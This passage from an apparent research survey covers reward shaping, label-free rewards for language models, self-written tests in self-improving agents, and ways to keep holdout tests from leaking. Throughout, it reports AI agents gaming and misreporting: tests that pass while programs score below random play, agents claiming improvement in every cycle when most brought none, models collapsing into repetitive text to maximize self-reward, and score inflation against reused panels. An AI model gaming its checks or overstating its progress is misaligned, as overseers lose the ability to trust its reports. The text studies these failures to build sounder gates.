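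Unlike signed progress, a potential based on the best accuracy so far doesn't reward an agent for relearning what it once knew or penalize it for forgetting. The agent could lose most of its skills and keep all the reward it had earned for them.

Designers can also convert an existing bonus instead of inventing a potential. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, give the bonus as usual until the last step of an episode and then subtract the total, adjusted for discounting. They prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged as long as the bonus doesn't depend on future actions. They tested three sizes of bonus in a small game where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. With the largest, the agent reached a stable policy after 1.26 million steps using the converted bonus, compared with 6.07 million using the original.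 With the smallest, the original was slightly faster. With the two larger sizes, the agent using the converted bonus solved the game only when the conversion also subtracted the average bonus at each step.

The method did less well in a harder game. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it and two similar methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. None of the three outperformed plain random network distillation, even though that bonus can change which policy is best. A guarantee about the best policy is little use if the agent never gets close to that policy. The paper's own method did outperform random network distillation. It alters the bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best, but it relies on the agent's own estimates of how good each action is.

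Bahrpeyma examines when such guarantees still hold under replay buffers, which store old experience for reuse, and reward normalization, which rescales rewards during training. Both can interfere with the cancellation, because a stored reward may come from an outdated potential and rescaled rewards may no longer offset each other.

Potentials can't fix a drive built only from learning, for a more basic reason. The theorems of Lidayan and colleagues protect a task reward from the extra reward added to it, and such a drive has no task reward. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the agent's total discounted reward over an unlimited future is −φ(h_0) whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one policy to another. With a fixed end point, it will prefer to finish with a high potential, and whether that is useful depends on what the potential measures. If the potential counts decoded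 pseudorandom sequences up to a maximum of a thousand, the agent can't earn reward forever but still has a reason to decode a thousand of them.

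## Whether signals the agent produces itself track the target

Even a drive with no loopholes may not rise and fall with the results designers want. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that learn from rewards based on their own answers. These rewards measure certainty or agreement rather than progress, but they use no outside labels (answers checked by a person or a program), so they show how far a model can get on information it produces itself.

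### Two rewards without labels

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The self-certainty reward measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ D_KL(U ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t))

x is the question, y is the model's response, and |y| is the number of tokens in it. The sum runs over every position t. π_θ(· | x, y_<t) gives the model's probabilities for the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and D_KL measures how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score is 0 for equal probabilities, 0.43 for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 2.08 for 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so a wrong answer scores as high as a right one given with the same confidence.

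For the majority-vote reward, the model answers the same question N times:

r(x, y_i) = 1 if ans(y_i) is the most frequent of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

If a model answers "12" five times, "15" twice and "9" once, the five "12" responses each get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, even if the right answer is 15.

### Early gains and later collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what such rewards teach. In the usual training objective, a model maximizes its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If a share p of its responses match the majority, the optimum for a fixed majority-vote reward is a share of

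p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, repeating this step raises the majority answer's share from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real training step moves the share only part of the way. He et al. prove that the share approaches 100%, assuming that the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share. They call this sharpening, because training strengthens whatever preference the model started with. Sharpening helps if the answers the model initially prefers are mostly right and does harm if they are mostly wrong. They extend the analysis to the confidence rewards.

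They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote training did as well as training on the true answers, or slightly better. Later the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. All five rewards they compared showed the same rise and fall, but the models failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns it | How training failed |
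|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most frequent answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from equal | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

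The probability reward favours short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. Ten tokens at 90% each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this problem, but a model can then raise its average by repeating a phrase it can easily predict.

He and colleagues tuned four settings for each reward. Some settings delayed the collapse considerably, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Results also varied widely between models. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while the reward stayed more than 80% accurate throughout for a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions.

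They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. It switched from a wrong answer to a right one on two problems, and from a right answer to a wrong one on the remaining problem.

Small datasets were an exception. Over 600 steps of majority voting, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. One training set consisted of 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answers to them were wrong. After 100 steps, the vote never matched a true answer, but the model's scores on competition problems still rose.

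Training on the test questions themselves, 40 problems from one competition without their answers, also improved the model's performance on those problems and on a second competition. The first gain is circular in that the reward uses the test questions, though not their answers. The second is better evidence that the reward can help on an independent test.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, look at a whole batch to explain how training on one set of mistakes improves answers to other questions, which sharpening a single answer can't explain. A training step adds up the changes from many questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. They estimate that, at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. One wrong vote therefore does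 little harm, unless wrong votes on many other questions push the parameters the same way.

A student who marks her own exercises could make occasional slips. If the slips are unrelated, they don't teach her any consistent error, and she still learns from the exercises she marks correctly. But if she has misunderstood minus signs, she will mark the same mistake as right in every exercise, and more practice will reinforce the mistake.

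Wilson and colleagues measured whether votes and true labels push a model in the same direction. They used the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two true-label updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because each question also contributes changes of its own. To correct for this, they split the questions into halves and computed

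c = X / √(YZ)

X is the cosine between a vote update from one half and a true-label update from the other. Y is the cosine between the two true-label updates, and Z is the cosine between the two vote updates. The corrected cosine is X / √(YZ). For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. Across five models, it was between 0.997 and 1.013. Values above 1 are possible because these are estimates. The widest intervals extended down to about 0.92.

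The errors cancel for the same reason that random steps don't take a walker very far. Split the vote update into a part that points along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. The length of the sideways part, relative to the true-label update, is R, where

R² = ε (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of questions, and ε is the share with wrong votes. For one question, s_e is the typical size of the sideways error, and s_g is the typical size of the true-label contribution. ρ_e measures how well the errors align with each other, and ρ_g measures the same for the true-label contributions.

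Suppose 40% of votes are wrong, s_e and s_g are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to one of the measured values. If the errors don't align at all, R is 0.26 for 256 questions and 0.04 for 10,000. If they align as well as the true-label contributions, R is 0.45 for 256 questions and never falls below 0.40 in larger batches. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors' measured alignment before training was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

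Wilson and colleagues also corrupted true labels on purpose. They flipped some at random, and others by a shared rule that marked the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right:

| Share of labels flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

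Random flips left the direction intact, while the same number of mistakes from the shared rule eventually reversed it. This is the clearest evidence in the study because only the pattern of the errors changed.

The two kinds of self-produced reward also differ on this test. On the same responses, majority voting had a corrected cosine of 0.997 and self-certainty had 0.902. After Wilson and colleagues controlled for response length, self-certainty reached 0.969, but on two Llama models it was between 0.76 and 0.79. Self-certainty favours confident answers on every question, so its errors share a direction, while votes differ from true labels only where the majority is wrong.

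The comparison leaves out questions on which a model's responses were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no update there. Votes can still produce one. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for one model, the corrected cosine was 0.985, but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Votes therefore add a good deal of movement on questions where true labels would cause none.

### Reconciling the two results

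True labels still led to better results. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, one with votes and one with true labels, and tested them on 500 competition problems after 20 steps. The accuracy of single responses rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. But voting mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, since the accuracy of a majority of 64 responses rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, while it reached 84.5% with true labels.

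Voting also corrected some answers. Of 66 hard test problems where the majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of voting, about three times as many as resampling would produce. The model hadn't trained on those problems, so the corrections must have come from training on other questions.

Even when every update points in the right direction, small errors can build up. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors from nine consecutive steps and found that they shared a slight direction, with an average cosine of 0.030 between steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. The accumulated error grew a little faster than unrelated errors would have, but much more slowly than the true-label signal. Nine steps are too few to show what happens after 1,000 steps.

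The studies also cover different stretches of training. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step for 26 steps, which is less than a quarter of their 29,000 questions, so the model saw few if any of them twice. The most stable run by He and colleagues made four passes over its data. The finding that votes give nearly the right direction early on is therefore compatible with the finding that prolonged training on them fails.

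The small datasets fit this account less well. Wilson et al. warn that errors may accumulate when a model repeats the same questions, but the model trained on 32 problems saw each one 600 times without collapsing. He et al. suggest that it memorized a few answers and otherwise changed little. By their measure, it moved about half as far from the original model as a model trained on 512 problems did. It may also have avoided collapse because the vote no longer distinguishes between responses once they all agree, which leaves the model little to learn.

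### Other models and subjects

Majority voting has worked best for models that were already good at the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested self-certainty and majority voting as rewards on several models, with 1,024 training problems. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for a maths-specialized model, on maths and science problems. A general model improved at science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, as it maximized agreement by converging on a single output.

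Rahman and colleagues also replaced some true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is close to the mistake a vote would make. Qwen models tolerated this on up to 70% of maths and science problems, but they got worse at 50% on problems about graphs (networks of points and links). Llama models got worse at 50% even in maths and science. Errors that cancel out in one subject may therefore not cancel out in another.

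A Llama model benefited from majority voting during reinforcement learning if it had first been trained on worked reasoning, and it benefited more if it had also been trained on a large amount of maths. Training on final solutions alone didn't have this effect. The same reward can therefore be useless for one version of a model and helpful for another.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse. Supplying true labels mainly for questions with wrong votes greatly reduced the collapse. Designers without labels couldn't use the same procedure, because choosing those questions required knowing which votes were wrong.

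Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards for programming on a small reasoning model in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* The best reached 16.6% on a coding benchmark after 30 steps, while training on real test results reached 15.4% at step 100. Scores under all four rewards then levelled off or declined, and the score under one of them, self-certainty, had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to about 1,000 or fewer at step 100. The model had become more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, which made its confidence less useful for telling them apart.

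A short period of confidence training didn't help later training either. Jin and colleagues took models from several points in the self-certainty run and trained them on real test results instead. Starting from step 50 led to 15.1%, about the same as starting from scratch, while starting from step 105 led to only 12.0%. Jin and colleagues didn't test majority voting, because votes are hard to count when different code can do the same thing.

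### Tests the agent writes for itself

Some agents judge their work with tests they have written. This could tell them more than their own confidence does, because running a program can reveal a mistake they didn't expect. But an agent can write tests that are too easy or that contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using programs that play Atari games. A language model had ten rounds to improve a program and could rewrite both the program and its tests in each round. The researchers measured real performance over 30 hidden episodes, under conditions the model couldn't observe, such as a game that sometimes repeated the previous action.

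In a test of seven models on five games without any protection, all 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the final programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest had a self-score of 1.00 but scored 0 in the game, compared with 68.4 for random play. Some models never found a good strategy. Others found one and later overwrote it, while their new tests continued to pass.

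Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, saw a similar gap in a pilot study where simulated users determined whether an agent's changes helped. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought no improvement or made things worse. A separate judge model read the complete work and its history, but it rejected 38% of real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful. More careful reading doesn't prevent such errors when the text lacks the necessary information, and they disappeared on another task where the work itself contained the evidence of success.

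### A limit on the agent's own evidence

Guo and colleagues express this as a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that a gate rejects a change that does no harm, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

P₊ is the distribution of the visible evidence when a change is harmless, and P₋ is the distribution when it is harmful. TV, the total variation distance between them, is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event.

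To see why the limit holds, let S be all the evidence on which the gate rejects a change. Then α = P₊(S) and β = 1 − P₋(S), so

α + β = 1 − [P₋(S) − P₊(S)]

The difference in brackets can't be larger than TV, which gives the inequality.

Suppose the only evidence is whether a change passes the agent's tests. If 95% of harmless changes pass and 75% of harmful ones do, TV is 0.2, so α + β must be at least 0.8. A gate that accepts every change that passes reaches this minimum, because it rejects 5% of harmless changes (α = 0.05) and accepts 75% of harmful ones (β = 0.75). Reducing β to 0.4 would require rejecting at least 40% of harmless changes. A gate that tossed a coin would have error rates adding up to 1, so these tests are only slightly better than chance.

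The inequality doesn't determine TV. An agent's tests could separate good changes from bad ones very well, in which case TV would be close to 1 and the limit would hardly matter. The limit also applies to outside evidence, which helps only if it makes harmful changes easier to recognize.

### Adding a sealed gate

Guo and colleagues' solution is SEAL, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. It lets the agent keep its own tests but takes away their power to approve a change. Each round has four steps:

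1. The agent proposes a new program and new tests.
2. A fixed audit scores the current program and the new one on hidden instances that the agent can't choose or inspect.
3. The system accepts the proposal if the new score, c, is at least b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where b is the current program's score and the last term is an allowance for small losses.
4. The agent receives only the verdict, and after a rejection the system keeps the old program and the old tests.

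The allowance prevents chance variation from blocking too many changes, but it also lets the score decline. If ρ is 0.1 and the current score is 20, a new program needs to score only 18. The next candidate is then compared with that program, so ten successive losses of 10% could reduce the score to about 7.

Because the audit selects updates, Guo and colleagues measured final performance with a separate evaluation that never affected acceptance. They compared SEAL with five alternatives on Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play:

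- **No gate.** The system kept every change.
- **Stricter tests.** The agent could make its tests harder but not easier.
- **Beat a baseline.** The new program had to beat a trivial one on a check that the agent wrote.
- **Own-test gate.** The agent's tests decided which version to keep.
- **Scores revealed.** The gate used the same audit as SEAL, but the agent also saw the audit scores.

The table gives the average final score from three runs. The number after ± is half the gap between the best and worst runs.

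| Model | No gate | Stricter tests | Beat a baseline | Own-test gate | SEAL | Scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
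| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL had the highest average for every model, tying once with the version that revealed audit scores. But scores varied widely between runs. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart, so its average of 35.1 does not reliably predict the score of another run. Gemini's improvement over no gate is much larger than the variation between its runs.

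The rules that only made the tests stricter helped little. A harder test can still cover the wrong conditions, and a program that beats a trivial baseline can still be worse than the one it replaces. Revealing the audit scores never raised the average and coincided with a large drop for Doubao, although three runs per model are too few to measure how much harm that leakage does.

These comparisons also didn't control how many proposals each agent made. When Guo and colleagues fixed that number in a small pilot with four models, the average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the own-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The own-test gate therefore produced about four-fifths of SEAL's improvement over no gate. All three versions found programs of similar quality, but the two gated versions were much better at keeping them. The case for an outside audit is thus weaker than the main results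 suggest, since much of the benefit came from being able to reject a change and keep the earlier version.

The audit can be wrong too. In one run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered real performance from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, which kept the program from getting worse but didn't recover the loss.

On three other games, SEAL did better than no gate in nine of twelve comparisons and tied in two. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without SEAL, so the gate had no good strategy to preserve.

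### Shared and independent errors

The evidence on both voting and self-written tests suggests that a signal with many errors can still be useful if the errors are unrelated, while a signal with fewer errors can mislead if they all favour the same mistake. The signal must also contain some information about the truth, because a coin toss makes unrelated errors too.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, give a precise version for agents that grade their past work and reuse it. U is the true value of a piece of work, r is the agent's grade, and V is a checker's grade. The two errors are

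b = r − U and ν = V − U

A checker helps correct the grades to the extent that its grade V follows the true value U and its error ν is uncorrelated with the agent's error b. Suppose the agent stores a wrong answer with a grade of 1, when its true value is 0. A second model with the same misconception also gives it 1, so checking raises confidence in the grade without correcting it. In experiments, more capable models graded more accurately, but their errors still correlated with the agent's.

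On a benchmark of database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues tested a correction to the grades an agent gives its own memories, using no true labels in the loop. Accuracy was 52.4% without memory and slightly higher, at 54.0%, with the agent's own flawed grades. With corrected grades, it was 56.9%.

Adding more judges has limited value when they make the same mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

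n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between votes. With γ = 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. If the voters' shared circumstances make most of them wrong on some questions, no number of extra votes will correct those answers.

Using separate language models doesn't automatically solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors correlate, more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Part of the vote's disadvantage may come from weighting weaker models' votes equally, but shared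 mistakes also limit how many errors voting can correct.

An agent can make its signal more independent by collecting new evidence. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), an agent's evaluator read the record of the agent's actions and also inspected the results directly. Removing those inspections lowered the average score on an automation benchmark by 2.7 points. He et al. found a similar advantage in arithmetic puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Their model did better when it checked its own solutions than when it rewarded itself for low entropy, though a less capable version succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

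What a test can detect matters more than who wrote it. *Small but Mighty* (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own code. The code's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of the rewrites that changed its behaviour, because the people who wrote the tests hadn't anticipated such edits. Generated tests more than doubled the detection rate, but they detect changes in behaviour, so they can't show on their own that a change is an improvement. For agents that work with images as well as text, *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a check the agent produces itself is only as reliable as it is independent of the agent's policy.

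An agent generally can't confirm from its own answers that its progress signal is independent of the objective it is tested on. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance error of a small vote from the case where the model's usual answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is right 60% of the time. By the paper's bound, a majority vote of 101 responses is wrong at most 13% of the time, and a vote of 401 is almost never wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same increase makes the vote almost certain to be wrong. The vote becomes more decisive in both cases, so the agent can't tell from agreement among its responses which case it is in.

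Designers therefore need some answers from outside the agent. Results based on answers from other tasks may not carry over. For example, the Qwen models were harmed much less by their own common mistakes in maths and science than in graph problems.

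## How much a protected test leaks through its results

Results from outside the agent help only if designers act on them, but each time they do, some information about the test enters training. Suppose a student answers 100 true-or-false questions without seeing them, and the examiner tells her only her total. If she changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the total, she will have full marks after about a hundred attempts. She would still do no better than chance on a different test, because she has learned nothing about the subject.

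This can also happen to someone who isn't trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 measurements and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the same holdout set. Each of the 500 measurements had matched the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and combining them added these small advantages together.

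### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout that reveals as little as possible. They call it Thresholdout. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average.
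3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, if a model scores 0.72 in training and 0.70 on the holdout, the test returns 0.72, so the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the holdout score is 0.55 instead, the test returns a number near 0.55 and uses up one unit of its budget.

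The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one record. The noise prevents the analyst from learning enough about individual items to fit them. The number of items the holdout needs grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget. An analyst can therefore ask very many questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

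In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout. In a second simulation, where 20 of the measurements were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so these results show that the method can work but don't test the guarantee.

The guarantee holds even if the first estimate doesn't come from a training set, so a learner could supply its own estimate of its loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The holdout would correct this estimate only when it was badly wrong. This would suit an agent whose progress signal is usually accurate, but one that often overrated itself would soon use up the budget.

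### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions again and again and see their scores on a public leaderboard. What matters there is each team's best score so far, so the Ladder protects only that number. Let R be the best loss released so far, starting at infinity, and let η be a fixed step size. For each submission, the algorithm does the following:

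1. It computes the submission's loss on the panel.
2. If the loss is below R − η, it rounds the loss to the nearest multiple of η, releases the result, and makes it the new R.
3. Otherwise, it releases the old R again.

Suppose η is 0.01 and R is 0.30. Submissions with losses of 0.312 and 0.294 both get the answer 0.30, because neither loss is lower than 0.30 by more than 0.01. A submission with a loss of 0.283 gets the answer 0.28. After that, a submission needs a loss below 0.27 to get a new answer.

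Each newly released score must be at least η lower than the last. If losses lie between 0 and 1, an η of 0.01 allows only about a hundred different releases, even over a million submissions. Lucky gains smaller than η never show up in the score, so entrants can't accumulate them.

With m submissions and n test items, the Ladder's worst-case error is of order (log(mn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's is of order √(m/n), and Blum and Hardt show that an entrant can produce an error this large by combining random guesses according to their scores. The competition site Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent this. The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than an ordinary leaderboard's for a handful of submissions but far stronger for thousands. For n = 10,000 and with constants omitted, going from 10 submissions to 10,000 raises the ordinary leaderboard's error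 from 0.03 to 1, but the Ladder's only from 0.10 to 0.12.

Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The rankings hardly changed. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm in such cases, but not that it was needed.

A progress drive can't simply use the Ladder's output as its loss. The released number never rises, so the agent could forget what it had learned without penalty, as it could with Lidayan and colleagues' potential based on best accuracy. Designers would have to keep the best version of the agent and discard the later ones.

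### Counting bits of feedback

Both methods work by limiting how many different things the analyst can learn. By the same count that Labiad and colleagues used, an analyst who has seen k bits of results can be in at most 2^k different situations when choosing the next step. If a procedure has probability β of misleading the analyst on fresh data, that probability is at most 2^k β after k bits of results.

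Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies this argument to programs that a language model improves in a loop. After k bits of feedback on N test items, a score can exceed the true value by an amount of order

√(k/N)

as a fraction of the score's range. For N = 10,000, with constants omitted:

- k = 10 gives √0.001, or about 0.03.
- k = 1,000 gives √0.1, or about 0.32.

A hundred times as much feedback allows ten times as much inflation. With the constants included, the bound for 95% confidence is

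r = √([(k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20] / 2N)

which gives 0.023 for 10 bits and 0.19 for 1,000.

This upper limit holds for any strategy. Gallego also proves that no general bound can grow more slowly, by constructing a search whose measured score rises at this rate while its true score stays the same. The search receives only yes-or-no comparisons, but its programs must be able to recognize groups of test items and behave differently on them. In a simulation with 48 items, six comparisons raised the measured score by about 14 points out of 100. These are worst cases, and an ordinary learner might receive a thousand bits and inflate its score very little.

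The formula helps to estimate how much circularity by selection can inflate a score. Choosing one reward out of 54,000, as Singh and colleagues did for their box-opening agent, conveys less than 16 bits. On a panel of 10,000 items, that can inflate a score by at most 0.027 at the same confidence. The drive would no longer be independent of the target, but the panel would still give a fairly accurate score.

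The panel leaks much more if a drive reads it at every step. If each of a thousand steps releases a 64-bit number, k can reach 64,000 and r is about 1.5. That is larger than the whole range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### A panel queried 8,000 times

Mittal and Gupta tested this kind of leakage on their own audit reward. An automated attacker made 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 items, seeing only the released scores and using them to choose its next change to the model. The gap is the progress measured on the reused panel minus the progress on fresh items. The threshold of 1.64 is the 2Δ_n from their finite-panel theorem. They repeated each test 20 times:

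| Release method | Average gap | Runs above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Fresh subsamples | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One-shot release | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The theorem's limit on the gap, 2Δ_n, depends on how many models the agent could reach. With the cap on losses and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.64 for a class of 8,000 models, one per query. The observed gap of 3.24 doesn't refute the theorem, because the attacker built each model in response to earlier scores and so could have reached far more than 8,000. If each query had released just one bit, there could have been 2^8,000 possible histories, and the limit would be about 34. No loss in the experiment could exceed 4.6, so the correct limit would not have ruled out any possible gap.

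Crossing the threshold means the assumed class of models was too small. Mittal and Gupta detected the gap only by scoring the model on fresh items.

Staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee a good result either. With fresh subsamples, the attacker still gained 1.37 of false progress on average, almost twice the 0.73 of audit progress in the stream-scoring experiment. The zero results are more encouraging, but they cover only one attack. Gallego's construction shows that even yes-or-no answers can, in principle, leak enough to inflate a score.

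A larger panel also helped protect the test. With raw scores, the attacker crossed the threshold in all 20 runs on panels of up to 800 items, and in none on panels of 3,200 or more.

In a separate test, Mittal and Gupta removed the protection and trained a model directly on a panel of 24 items. Its apparent progress was +2.39, but its true progress on fresh items was −1.50, so it would have earned a large reward for becoming much worse. Penalizing rises in loss made no difference, because the loss on those 24 items had fallen. This is circularity by reading, so the test shows what happens when a panel becomes training data, not how fast a protected panel leaks through its scores.

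### Releasing only decisions

Designers may lose little by withholding scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, research agents developed models for eight datasets, and in one condition they were told only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This one-bit Ladder also gives usable guarantees. With 5,000 items and at most 50 queries, the measured accuracy of the first model to set a record is within 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. For the seventh, the margin is 4.7 points, because there are about 14 million ways to place seven records among 50 queries.

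The same paper notes that heavily reused benchmarks have usually led to much less overfitting than the worst case allows. Its explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. A fresh agent could largely reproduce a model's performance from a 32-token prompt, which has little room for quirks of the test. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder. Neither reason applies to an agent that exploits the test as hard as it can. When the agents had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximize the score by any means, 38 of 102 models scored over 10% better on validation than on the holdout.

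Guo and colleagues limited their SEAL gate to one bit for the same reason, but even a series of verdicts can guide an agent towards a panel's quirks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a gate called REUSE that allows for this. In each round, an agent proposes K changes, and the gate reveals only which one it promoted, if any. Designers choose α, the total risk they will accept of ever promoting a change that isn't an improvement. The gate divides this risk among all the comparisons that could arise. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison receives

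δ = α w_t v_p / [C(t−1, p) K^(p+1)]

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions in the earlier rounds, and K^p is the number of ways to choose which change won each time. Another factor of K covers the current candidates. The weights w_t and v_p each sum to at most 1 and spread the risk over rounds and promotion counts.

The gate requires more evidence as time goes on. Suppose α is 0.05, K is 8, the panel has 10,000 tasks, and the old and new versions differ on a tenth of them. By the paper's approximate formula, the gate can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round. In round 100, after five promotions, the improvement has to be about 3.1 points. An agent that improves in small steps could therefore make real progress and never be promoted.

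Sun and colleagues tested the REUSE gate on a language model that improved a classifier over 200 rounds, with 30 runs for each panel size. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false under rival methods, while REUSE made no false promotions. This helped identify which improvements were real, but REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best rival's, so the false promotions apparently did little lasting damage here.

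Designers can also decide first how many changes they will accept, then build a panel large enough for that number. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for the panel size that keeps the true loss from each accepted change below a chosen limit.

### Gains that did not transfer

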